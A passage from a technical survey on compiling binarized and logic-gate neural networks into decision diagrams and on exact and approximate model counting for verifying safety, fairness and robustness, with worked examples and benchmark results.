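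The theorem is about formulas, but it carries over to some networks. If a network has one hidden neuron per clause and an AND as its output neuron, compiling it gate by gate means combining the clauses one at a time. It is unclear how often trained networks behave like this. One hint is that without its propagation step, BDD4BNN failed to compile two networks that it compiled quickly with the step. The function was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the intermediate work.

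One partial remedy is to choose which clauses to combine first. De Colnet and Mengel mention heuristics for this by Narodytska and Walsh that worked well on certain configuration problems. Top-down compilers such as D4 avoid the problem because they record the steps of a search instead of combining diagrams, though their output can still be large. Searching for a better vtree during compilation can also help a lot, as it did for one of Van den Broeck and Darwiche's hardware circuits. But all the neurons must share a vtree when the apply operation combines them, and a vtree that suits some neurons may be bad for others. Also, 256 inputs can be ordered in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways, and there are even more vtrees, so any search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

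### Which systems are guaranteed to compile

De Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, give conditions under which compilation is certain to succeed. They consider an AND of constraints of any kind, not just ORs of literals. A network can be written this way by giving each neuron a variable and a constraint that sets the variable equal to the neuron's output.

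Two numbers have to be small. One is the treewidth k of the incidence graph, which has a point for every variable and every constraint, and a line from each constraint to each variable it contains. The other, w, measures how many states a constraint can be in after we fix some of its variables.

| Constraint | States, in any variable order |
| --- | --- |
| OR of literals | 2 |
| Parity | 2 |
| At least t of n literals | proportional to the smaller of t and n − t |
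| Weighted sum with integer weights | at most 2S + 1, where S is the sum of the absolute weights |

Compilation into a structured d-DNNF then takes time 2^O(w·k), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. (Strictly, w is the width of the constraint's circuit on the worst vtree, which for the last two rows can grow as the square of the number in the table.)

For the grid network above, the row and column constraints have at most three states and the treewidth is n, so by the theorem compilation takes time 2^O(n), up to a polynomial factor. This matches the 2^Ω(n) lower bound up to a constant factor in the exponent.

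The example network's incidence graph has treewidth 2. In a dense layer, every neuron's constraint contains every input, so the treewidth is at least the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 50 binarized neurons, k is at least 50 and w can also be about 50 or more. The guarantee is then far weaker than the trivial one from a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

De Colnet and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can remove w from the exponent. For every k, they construct systems with treewidth proportional to k and constraints whose OBDDs have a width of order n·k. Every structured d-DNNF for these systems has size (n/k)^Ω(k). The systems describe groups of mutually connected points in a graph, so they don't look much like neural networks.

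Most lower bounds of this kind are for specially built functions, but *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) gives width-based bounds for OBDDs and structured DNNFs that apply to any AND of ORs, or OR of ANDs, without negation. Ordinary negation-free formulas with large width therefore also need large diagrams.

### When the count itself is the problem

Exact counting for networks is #P-hard, so we can't expect any form with fast counting to be quick to compile for every network.

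But even when a compiler runs out of memory, the function's solutions may still be easy to count in some other way. As de Colnet and colleagues note, some functions, including systems of parity equations, have easily counted solutions but no small d-DNNF. A satisfiable Tseitin formula is an example. If its graph is connected and has V vertices and E edges, the formula has exactly 2^(E − V + 1) solutions, which we can find by linear algebra. Yet its DNNFs are exponentially large for graphs of high treewidth.

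### Inputs that are not bits

Cameras and sensors produce numbers rather than bits. If each bit of a pixel becomes its own variable, a 28×28 image with 8 bits per pixel needs 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 variables.

| | Black and white | 8 bits per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input variables | 784 | 6,272 |
| Possible images | about 10²³⁶ | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| OBDD nodes for one neuron with weights ±1 | at most 154,056 | at most 7.4 million |

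The last figure is surprisingly low. The eight bits of a pixel have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the neuron's total can reach 199,920. If we read the image pixel by pixel, the diagram may have to distinguish that many running totals at each of 6,272 depths, which gives a bound of about 1.3 billion nodes. But the weights are all powers of two, and Abío and colleagues prove that such constraints have small OBDDs if we read the lowest bit of every pixel first, then the next bit of every pixel, up to the highest. After reading the lowest bits, we only need to keep the carry, as in addition by hand.

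The difficulty here is combining neurons over eight times as many variables. Single neurons aren't the obstacle, because the same order works for every neuron in the layer.

Abío and colleagues split each weight that isn't a power of two into a sum of powers of two, for example 9 into 8 + 1, and give each part its own copy of the input. This works well for SAT solvers. For counting, we would have to force the copies to be equal and then remove them, and de Colnet's lower bound implies that this sometimes makes the diagram large.

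Encoding pixels as bits also makes it harder to specify properties and probabilities. The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how different two grayscale images are, because changing a pixel from 127 to 128 is invisible to the eye but flips all eight bits (01111111 to 10000000), while changing it from 0 to 128 flips only one. We can still describe a region such as "every pixel within five levels of the original", because each pixel needs only a small diagram for its allowed range. But "there is a pedestrian ahead" has no such description, just as no short formula defines which images show a 1. Probabilities need more care because the eight bits within a pixel usually aren't independent, even if the pixels are independent of one another.

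Using fewer levels reduces the number of bits each input needs. A temperature sorted into eight ranges, for example, takes only three bits. This is harmless if the deployed system sorts its inputs in the same way, because the guarantee then covers both the sorting step and the network. If the deployed network reads the original temperatures, it may give different answers within a single range, while the compiled diagram gives only one answer for the whole range.

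### Replacing smooth activations with steps

When Shi and colleagues replace a trained network's sigmoids with step functions, the compiled diagram represents the modified network exactly, but it is exact for the original network only if the replacement doesn't change the classification of any input.

Replacing a sigmoid with a step is harmless in the output neuron if we round the output anyway. Kennedy, Kindo and Choi point out in *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* that a step is equivalent to rounding a sigmoid's output. Hidden neurons are different because they pass their values on. A sigmoid can output 0.4 or 0.8, and the next neuron reacts to the difference, but a step turns these into 0 and 1.

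We can see the effect in the example network. Lower the thresholds of h1 and h2 from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold of y from 2 to 1.1. With steps, this changes nothing, because the sums are whole numbers. Now suppose that this network originally had sigmoids in its hidden layer. For the input A = 0, B = C = 1:

| Neuron | Sum minus threshold | Sigmoid output | Step output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
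| h1 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 1 |
| Total for y, compared with 1.1 | – | 1.195, so y = 1 | 1, so y = 0 |

The two networks agree on the other seven inputs, and the sigmoid network computes B. With the same input probabilities as before, they agree 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, C is 1, which stood for a hazard. The probability of proceeding into a hazard is 0.01 for the step network and 0.02 for the sigmoid network, so the "exact" figure computed from the step network would be half the true one.

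Accuracy on test images can't rule this out. The drop in accuracy that Tang and colleagues report means the two versions of their network disagree on at least 0.5% of the test images, but it is weak evidence of how often they disagree on other inputs.

Any network with binary inputs and a yes/no output computes a Boolean function, including the sigmoid network in the example and networks with ReLU activations (which output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise). That function is hard to find because the hidden neurons pass on numbers rather than bits, so we can't compile them one at a time. If the step network is the one in use, there is no gap between it and the network we compile.

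### Size compared with language models

Exact compilation has been done only for networks far smaller than even a small language model. The largest network that BDD4BNN compiled has about 47,000 binary weights, and its diagrams cover only small regions of inputs. The convolutional networks that Shi and colleagues compiled over all inputs have about 25 weights and biases each. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 20,000 times the size of BDD4BNN's largest network. Its activations are also not step functions, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 17,000 input bits.

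## Networks trained, bounded or built to stay compilable

If a network is too hard to compile, we may be able to train a similar one whose diagrams stay small, or build one from simpler parts. We can also stop compiling early and accept a range for the probability instead of an exact value.

### Training with a weight budget

An OBDD for a neuron with integer weights has O(nW) nodes, so limiting the aggregate weight W also limits the diagram's size. Shi and colleagues got small integer weights by training normally and then cutting off digits. Kennedy and colleagues instead set a budget B in advance and look for the best integer weights with W ≤ B.

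They prove that this search is NP-hard if "best" means the lowest squared error on the training data. The combination of integer weights and a budget makes training NP-hard, though neither restriction does so alone.

The problem becomes manageable with a different measure, the likelihood of the training data. Kennedy and colleagues treat the neuron as a naive Bayes classifier with inputs of ±1. An input with weight w agrees with the correct label with probability σ(w), where σ is the sigmoid. A weight of 0 means 50% agreement, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The bias works similarly, giving label 1 a probability of σ(b). The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum with a separate term for each weight:

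score(w) = (number of agreements) × ln σ(w) + (number of disagreements) × ln σ(−w).

Because the terms are separate, we can divide up the budget one input at a time. Let LL[n, B] be the best total for the bias and the first n inputs when they use exactly B units. Then

LL[n, B] = max over u from 0 to B of (scoreₙ[u] + LL[n − 1, B − u]),

where scoreₙ[u] is the better of the scores for the weights u and −u on input n, and LL[0, B] is the best score for a bias of ±B. The table has about nB cells and each needs at most B + 1 comparisons, so the running time is O(nB²).

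Kennedy and colleagues give an example with 100 training cases, of which 25 have label 1. Input X₁ agrees with the label in 66 cases and X₂ in 90. The scores are:

| Units spent | Bias | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −69 | −69 | −69 |
| 1 | −56 | −65 | −41 |
| 2 | −63 | −81 | −33 |
| 3 | −80 | −107 | −35 |

With two units, the best choice is to assign one to the bias and one to X₂, which gives −56 − 69 − 41 = −166. Assigning both to X₂ gives −171. The best total for any budget is −154, which uses four units, with a bias of −1, a weight of 1 for X₁ and a weight of 2 for X₂.

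The unit for X₁ doesn't change any decision, though, because the neuron outputs 1 when x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 ≥ 0, which is true exactly when x₂ is +1. Likelihood rewards accurate probabilities rather than correct answers, so some of the budget can go to weights that don't affect the output.

Allowing weights in steps of 1/k gives the method a finer choice of probabilities, but multiplying the weights by k to make them integers again increases the bound on the OBDD by a factor of k. The method can also approximate a neuron that was trained in the ordinary way, by finding the budgeted weights whose probability distribution is closest to that neuron's. This helps because ordinary training usually gives higher accuracy than maximum likelihood.

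Kennedy and colleagues tested this second version on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, using images of 784 black-and-white pixels. The budgeted neurons were nearly as accurate as the originals and more accurate than neurons with truncated weights, and they had much smaller OBDDs.

However, truncation is a weak baseline. In the example, the best unrestricted weights are −1.10, 0.66 and 2.20. Truncating them sets the weight of X₁ to 0, while rounding them to the nearest integer gives the same answer as the table. When the budget is large enough, the best integer is always one of the two nearest to the unrestricted weight, so the advantage over rounding may be much smaller than over truncation.

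For one neuron that distinguishes 4s from 9s, W was 179, so nW is about 140,000. Kennedy and colleagues used the neuron's OBDD to measure how far inputs are from the decision boundary. Over all 2⁷⁸⁴ images, the weighted sum was on average 13.35 from the threshold and never equal to it. For a neuron with arbitrary weights, even deciding whether any input comes within a given distance of the threshold is NP-complete.

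The size guarantee covers only individual neurons. Kennedy and colleagues propose replacing every neuron in a trained network with a budgeted one and then combining the OBDDs, but nothing limits the size of the combined diagram. As with rounding, the results apply to the deployed system only if it runs the budgeted version.

### Bounding a neuron instead of compiling it

Fixing a few inputs is often enough to determine a neuron's output. Borowski and Choi (2023), in *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, search for such partial settings, starting with the shortest. After fixing some inputs, they compute the lowest and highest sums that the others can still produce. The output must be 1 if the lowest sum reaches the remaining threshold, and 0 if the highest sum falls short of it.

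The search branches on the unset input with the largest absolute weight, since setting that input can do the most to settle the output. It is a best-first search that always continues from the partial setting that needs the fewest further inputs to settle the output. Each settled path tightens a bound on the probability that the neuron outputs 1. The total probability of the paths to output 1 is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total for output 0 is an upper bound.

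For h1, which outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, the bounds meet after three paths of each kind. The input probabilities are again 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Path to output 1 | Lower bound | Path to output 0 | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.10 | A = 0, B = 0 | 0.60 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | 0.46 | A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | 0.56 |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 | 0.55 | A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 | 0.55 |

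Adding the probabilities is correct because the paths come from a single decision tree and so never overlap. The shortest sufficient conditions for h1, which are "A and B", "A and not C" and "B and not C", do overlap. Each covers two of the eight inputs, so adding their counts gives six, but h1 is 1 on only four inputs. Borowski and Choi therefore shorten the paths to explain a decision but use the full paths for counting.

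Taking the shortest paths first makes sense when all input assignments are equally likely, since a path that fixes k of n input variables covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ assignments. With other distributions it can be a poor order. Here the shortest path to output 1 has probability 0.10, while the next one has 0.36.

Borowski and Choi tried the search on a neuron with 784 inputs that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The neuron outputs 1 on about 4.57 × 10²³⁵ of the 1.01 × 10²³⁶ possible images, or 45%. The search brought the bounds within five percentage points of each other after 65,176 paths, while an earlier depth-first method needed 176,219. On average over all 45 pairs of digits, the depth-first method needed 2.7 times as many paths.

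The bounds met after about 450,000 paths in total, which is surprisingly few for 784 inputs, probably because training used a strong penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. A tree with that many paths needs at least 19 inputs, and this neuron probably uses only a few dozen pixels. The penalty also lowers accuracy. A neuron that tells 4s from 8s classified only 92.9% of its training images correctly.

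A tree quickly becomes too large unless many weights are zero. If a neuron fires when at least 15 of its 30 equally weighted inputs are on, its tree has about 300 million paths, but its OBDD has only 15 × 16 = 240 nodes because paths can share nodes. Best-first search must also store every unfinished path, so it can run out of memory.

*Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS* (Boyce and Choi, 2025) combines early stopping with this kind of sharing. An anytime compiler can stop at any point and still give a valid answer. A summary from Choi's university, *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025), describes a compiler whose intermediate OBDDs are lower and upper bounds on the neuron's function. According to the summary, the method can scale to neurons with over a thousand features, compared with dozens for other compilers.

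The number of features only roughly predicts how hard a neuron is to compile. A neuron with 1,000 weights of ±1 never needs more than about 250,000 nodes, while the grid-shaped neurons from the lower-bound proofs need exponentially many. No compiler can finish compiling large neurons of that kind, but an anytime compiler can still return bounds for them.

### From one neuron to a network

We can't simply pass the probability intervals on to the next layer. Suppose we stop the search on h1 after the first row of the table, so that P(h1) is between 0.10 and 0.60. P(h2) is 0.28, and y is h1 AND h2. Multiplying gives a range of 0.028 to 0.168, but P(y) is 0.19. The range is wrong because h1 and h2 share inputs.

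Passing on the bounding functions does work. At this point the lower bound on h1 is the function "A AND B", and the upper bound is "A OR B". Substituting them into the output neuron gives:

- Lower bound on y: A AND B, with probability 0.10
- Upper bound on y: (A OR B) AND (B OR C), with probability 0.24.

If the output neuron had a negative weight on h1, we would swap the two bounds. The bounds on y can differ only on inputs where the bounds on some hidden neuron differ, so the gap for y is at most the sum of the gaps for the hidden neurons. This guarantee is weak for wide layers. With 100 hidden neurons, gaps of 0.0001 each guarantee only that the output gap is at most 0.01.

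If we bound a neuron in a deeper layer, a search that covers 95% of its possible input settings may still miss most of the settings that occur, because the previous layer doesn't produce them all equally often. Borowski and Choi bound only single neurons, and there seem to be no published experiments that pass such bounds through a whole network.

A simpler version propagates only the outputs of constant neurons. In *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions* (2021), Briscoe, Rague and colleagues check whether a neuron's lowest and highest possible sums give the same output. If so, the neuron is constant, and they add its contribution to the next layer's biases, which can make more neurons constant. In the example network, fixing B to 1 makes h2 constant, so y equals h1.

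We could also bound the probability of the formula for the whole network at once. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a method for formulas too large to compile fully. One circuit records the satisfying assignments found so far, and another uses the non-satisfying ones. The true probability lies between their results. The method was designed for training with logical rules, but it could also apply to a network written as clauses, since that is a formula too.

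### Sparse networks with low thresholds

Researchers have also changed BNN training to remove connections and lower thresholds, so that the networks are easier for SAT solvers to handle. Both changes should help compilation too.

*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) allows a weight to be 0 as well as ±1. During training, a weight becomes 0 whenever its real-valued copy is close enough to zero. On MNIST, this reduced the number of nonzero parameters from 623,000 to 32,000, while accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. Accuracy rose on two harder datasets.

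They also trained neurons to be stable, meaning their output stays the same for all allowed changes to an image. They checked this by passing lower and upper bounds on the inputs through the layers. About 40% of the neurons became stable, and the SAT solver ran three to six times faster. But stable neurons don't guarantee a robust network. In one comparison on MNIST, the number of images with an adversarial input rose from 13 to 43 out of 100.

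Model counting was also easier on the sparse networks. An approximate counter finished about 80% of the cases within ten minutes, whereas Baluta and colleagues needed 24 hours for a network with about 50,000 parameters. The sparse networks have fewer nonzero parameters, so the gain comes from removing weights rather than from handling more of them.

Jia and Rinard (2020) found in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that the location of the zeros also matters. In a small convolutional network trained with the method above, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer were. Giving each weight its own trainable on/off switch spread the zeros more evenly, raising the shares to 84% overall and 91% in the first layer. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

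For a larger network, they added a training penalty on thresholds above 5:

| | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, strongest penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average threshold | 148 | 2.7 | 124 | 2.1 |
| Average solving time | 41 minutes | 0.005 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 0.009 seconds |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.3% | 53.9% | 35.2% |

The loss of accuracy is modest on MNIST but severe on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

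Low thresholds also make a layer easier to compile. After reading 32 of 64 inputs, ten dense neurons can have up to 4.3 billion combinations of running totals, one for each setting of those 32 inputs. If each neuron needs only three true literals to fire, its total only has to be counted up to 3, which leaves at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Lower thresholds strengthen the compilation guarantee from de Colnet and colleagues because each constraint has fewer states. Removing connections can lower the treewidth but doesn't always, since even sparse random graphs can have high treewidth.

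Jia and Rinard's results all come from a SAT solver that searches for one adversarial input. It is still unknown how much smaller the diagrams of their networks would be.

### Networks made of logic gates

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that have no weights after training. Each neuron is one of 16 possible two-input logic gates, including AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The connections are random and fixed, so training only chooses the gates. The example network needs only two gates, one to compute "A OR NOT C" and another to combine the result with B using AND.

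Gates have no slopes for training to follow, so Petersen and colleagues replace them temporarily:

1. Let values range from 0 to 1, and replace each gate with a smooth formula. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.
2. Give each neuron 16 trainable numbers, and convert them into proportions that add up to 1. The neuron outputs the average of all 16 gates, weighted by these proportions.
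3. Train the numbers by gradient descent.
4. Keep only the gate with the largest proportion in each neuron.

For example, a neuron that is 90% AND and 10% OR outputs 0.1 for the inputs 1 and 0. After step 4 it is an AND gate and outputs 0. Most neurons end up with almost all their weight on one gate, so on MNIST this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1%.

The smooth formulas treat a gate's inputs as independent, the same mistake that gave 0.154 instead of 0.19 for the example network. This is harmless here because the formulas are used only for training, and the finished network computes with bits.

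The network has a group of output gates for each class and predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s. These networks classify over a million MNIST images per second on one processor core, with more than 97.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest reached only about 62%.

Accuracy is still a limitation of differentiable logic networks. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) explain that the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers, and that adding gates doesn't reliably help. They trained logic networks to imitate ordinary neural networks on 20 tabular tasks. Accuracy improved by up to 15%, but the benefit varied between datasets.

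*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) instead keeps step neurons. Its method learned a multiplication circuit with nine neurons, while an exact search found that the smallest circuit of comparable gates has eight.

A two-input gate has an OBDD with at most three decision nodes, so compiling single neurons is trivial. Combining them can still be hard, because gates can represent any Boolean formula and the earlier hardness results therefore apply to these networks too. Their main advantage is that each gate has few inputs, so after three layers a gate depends on at most 2³ = 8 of the network's inputs and its truth table has at most 256 rows. The hard part is then the final count, which combines all the output gates.

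### Verifying logic gate networks

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) verified networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They used five datasets, covering credit, income (two versions), law school and criminal justice.

One property was fairness, which requires that if the network is confident enough about one person, it gives the same answer for anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The network's confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output, so 90 ones for the winning class and 30 for the rest gives 0.75. The robustness property is similar, but allows small changes to numerical features instead.

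Kresse and colleagues put two copies of the network into one formula and use a SAT solver to search for a pair of people that breaks the fairness rule. If no such pair exists, the rule holds for all possible inputs. They repeat the search with different confidence levels to find the lowest level at which the network is fair.

For one of the largest criminal-justice networks, each query took under ten seconds. The full search for a confidence level finished within eight hours for every dataset except German Credit, where it failed for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks in earlier verification studies. On the two-class income data, accuracy was 82.6% with 150 output gates and 83.4% with 300.

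Adding output gates made verification much slower, while adding gates to earlier layers made little difference. This fits the networks' structure, because each output gate depends on at most eight inputs however wide the earlier layers are, but each extra output gate makes the final count take longer.

A SAT solver doesn't show how many people an unfair rule affects. For some of these datasets, we could find out without a diagram by checking every possible input. The income data has three numerical features with at most 20 levels each and four categorical features. Even with ten values per categorical feature, that makes 80 million possible people, which a fast logic gate network could process in a minute or two. German Credit has 16 features, so it would be a better test for compilation. No published work seems to have compiled differentiable logic gate networks into OBDDs or SDDs yet.

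A diagram can sometimes replace the network altogether. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) does this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose decisions come from large tables. The diagrams give the same advice as the tables in every listed situation. We can check safety rules on them as we would on a compiled network, and the counterexamples found this way were all real violations in the original tables. This approach requires an existing table with a decision for every situation, and tasks such as reading handwritten digits have no such table.

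## Exact compilation compared with approximate counting, bounds and sampling

A safety decision rarely depends on the exact value of a probability. If the limit is one failure in a million, it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is two or three in a billion. An estimate or a range may therefore be enough, and some methods that produce them also work on networks that nobody can compile.

### Halving the solutions at random

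An approximate counter estimates a model count without finding every model. ApproxMC, the counter inside the tool of Baluta and colleagues, does this with random parity constraints. To make one, it picks a random subset of the input variables and requires the number of 1s among them to be even or odd, again at random. Each satisfying input has a 50% chance of meeting the constraint, so m constraints leave about one satisfying input in 2ᵐ. The counter works as follows:

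1. Add parity constraints until few enough solutions are left to list.
2. List them with a SAT solver, and have the solver prove that there are no others.
3. Multiply their number by 2ᵐ.
4. Repeat with new random constraints, and report the median of the results.

Written in the order A, B, C, the satisfying inputs of the example network are 010, 110 and 111. The constraint that A and C contain an even number of 1s keeps 010 and 111, which gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. The odd version keeps only 110 and gives 2. There are 16 possible constraints, of which twelve give 2 or 4, two give 6 and two give 0. The average is exactly 3, the correct count. (In practice ApproxMC lists the solutions of such a small problem and returns the exact count.)

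The estimates vary less, relative to their size, when more solutions remain after the random constraints are added. Any two solutions satisfy a random constraint independently of each other, so the variance of the number remaining is at most its mean. If 50 solutions remain on average, the standard deviation is at most about 7, or 14% of the mean.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If N is the true count and c the estimate, the guarantee is

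P(N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·N) ≥ 1 − δ.

Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if the estimate is 1,000, the true count is between 556 and 1,800 with at least 80% confidence. The tolerance is a ratio, so the same relative error bound applies to rare and common failures.

A smaller tolerance requires listing more solutions in each round. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit per round as 9.84·(1 + ε/(1 + ε))·(1 + 1/ε)², which is about 72 solutions for ε = 0.8 and 1,300 for ε = 0.1. On three fairness queries, Baluta and colleagues found that counting with the smaller tolerance took 16 times as long on average.

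A smaller δ requires more rounds. If each round has a 25% chance of missing the allowed range, the median of nine rounds has at most a 5% chance of missing it, because at least five rounds would have to miss. With ε = 0.1, reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 made two of the three fairness queries almost five times slower, and the third exceeded the 24-hour limit. The counts changed by only about 10% across all these settings, so the actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows.

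Baluta and colleagues' tool treats all inputs as equally likely. They leave other input distributions to future work.

### The 960 robustness queries

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 BNNs with up to 51,410 parameters and turned questions about them into 1,056 counting problems. Their tool solved 1,025 of these within 24 hours each. Yang and colleagues later used the 960 problems about robustness as a benchmark. These problems concern images of handwritten digits with 10×10 black-and-white pixels. Half involve ordinary BNNs, and the other half involve adversarially trained BNNs, whose training data included adversarial inputs.

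In 11 of 16 comparisons, the ordinary network had a lower average count of adversarial inputs than the adversarially trained one. But the averages differ by more than a factor of 1.8 in only one of the 16 comparisons, so the approximate counter's guarantee doesn't by itself establish which network is better in the other 15, whereas an exact count would.

Baluta and colleagues translate each neuron into clauses, which can produce formulas with over three million variables. Yang and colleagues built a faster counter that keeps each neuron as a single constraint and tracks how many of its literals are true and how many are undecided. For example, h1 is 1 when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true, so the counter can set h1 to 1 as soon as A and B are 1. If h1 is 0 and A is 1, it can set B to 0 and C to 1.

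With the same tolerance of 0.8 and failure probability of 0.2 for the approximate counters, and a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, the results were:

| Counter | Answer | Form of the neurons | Queries answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues' counter | Approximate | Built-in constraints | 868 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Approximate | Weighted sums | 816 |
| ApproxMC | Approximate | Clauses | 770 |
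| Ganak | Exact | Clauses | 424 |

The comparison didn't include BDD4BNN, which Zhang and colleagues had already found to be faster than Baluta and colleagues' tool, so it's unclear whether compilation or the new counter is faster on these networks.

All 960 queries are also small enough to answer by brute force. The largest regions, in which exactly five pixels differ from the original image, contain about 75 million images. A program that checked a million images per second would need 75 seconds for each of these and less than three hours for the whole benchmark. In 600 of the queries at most two pixels can differ, which leaves only 5,051 images. Ganak must have failed on at least 176 of those. The benchmark is useful for comparing counters with each other, but it doesn't show that problems of this size need a counter.

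### What a certificate for an estimate covers

A certificate for an approximate count can't prove that the estimate is close to the true count, because the random constraints may have produced a poor one. Tan and colleagues proved the algorithm's guarantee once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For each run, a certificate shows that the program followed the algorithm.

The certificate records how many parity constraints each round used and which solutions remained. A checker confirms each solution by substituting it into the formula. To confirm that the list is complete, it uses a solver to produce a proof that no other solution exists, and a formally verified program checks that proof. The checker can ignore most of the solver calls that ApproxMC makes while searching for the right number of constraints.

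The checker has to assume that the random bits are truly random. Even if they are, a certified estimate can fall outside the tolerance with probability up to δ, which is usually set to 20%. Certified exact counts, such as those of Bryant and colleagues, don't have this chance of error. For both approximate and exact counts, someone must also check that the constraints describe the right network.

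Yang and colleagues extended the system to their built-in neuron constraints, which raised the number of queries with fully checked counts from 41 to 827. The older system had produced 663 counts with certificates but could check few of them in time. Its certificates list the value of every variable in every solution, including the huge number that the translation into clauses adds. On the queries that both systems could certify, of which there were at most 41, the new system was 218 times faster.

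Certification also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites its constraint by negating the literals. For example, "h1 is 0" means that at least two of NOT A, NOT B and C are true. The code did not make the same change in its records of the literals, so it could draw false conclusions about their values. Yang and colleagues write that this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

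Tan and colleagues similarly found that the original ApproxMC had a bug in how its solver handled parity constraints, a slight bias in its random bits, and some random seeds that could make it run forever. Neither its developers nor its users had reported any of these problems.

### Guaranteed ranges for networks with continuous inputs

Most networks in use have continuous inputs and smooth or ReLU activations, so the methods above don't apply to them. Branch and bound can still find a range that contains the probability of failure. It divides the problem into cases and tries to prove that each case is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Each settled case narrows the range, as in Borowski and Choi's search on a single neuron.

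Suppose a network has one input, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and fails whenever the input is above 0.3. If we don't know this, we can split the interval in half repeatedly:

| Undecided part | Part proved unsafe | Range for the probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.375 to 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

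With one input, a single box contains the boundary between safe and unsafe, and each split halves the uncertainty. With five inputs, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface that passes through many boxes, and halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number it passes through by about 2⁴ = 16. With hundreds of inputs, this kind of splitting is infeasible unless large parts of the input space are easy to prove safe or unsafe.

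*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space into boxes. Li and colleagues choose the splits more carefully, by running the network on sample inputs from the undecided box with the highest probability and then fitting a regression tree, whose cuts tend to follow the safety boundary. They use a separate program, CROWN, to try to prove each new box safe or unsafe. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample widens the computed probability range without making it incorrect.

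They tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks, which give advice to avoid aircraft collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. The ranges for the probability of safety were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took between 47 and 386 seconds, while the basic method didn't finish within two hours. For a rocket-landing controller with 9 inputs and 5 layers of 20 neurons, the ranges took at most 34 seconds but were 0.08 to 0.65 wide. (Li and colleagues stopped splitting sooner on the rocket controller, so part of the difference comes from that choice.)

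The narrowest ACAS Xu range puts the probability of safety between 0.9847 and 1, so the network may fail on anywhere from none to about 1.5% of inputs. A range like this is useful if a 2% failure rate is acceptable, but it is almost no help in determining whether the rate is below one in a million.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden neurons instead of inputs. A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its input sum stays on one side of zero, so each split separates the positive and negative cases. After enough splits, the whole network is linear in every case, and the range for the probability shrinks to a single value. The number of cases can double with every neuron, but it doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs.

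They tested whether networks keep the right answer with at least 95% probability when small random noise is added to the input. The table shows the share of these questions that each method settled within two minutes, with the average time for neuron splitting:

| Network | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on neurons | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 40% | 100% | 2.7 seconds |
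| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% | 65 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 43% | 100% | 7.2 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 64 seconds |

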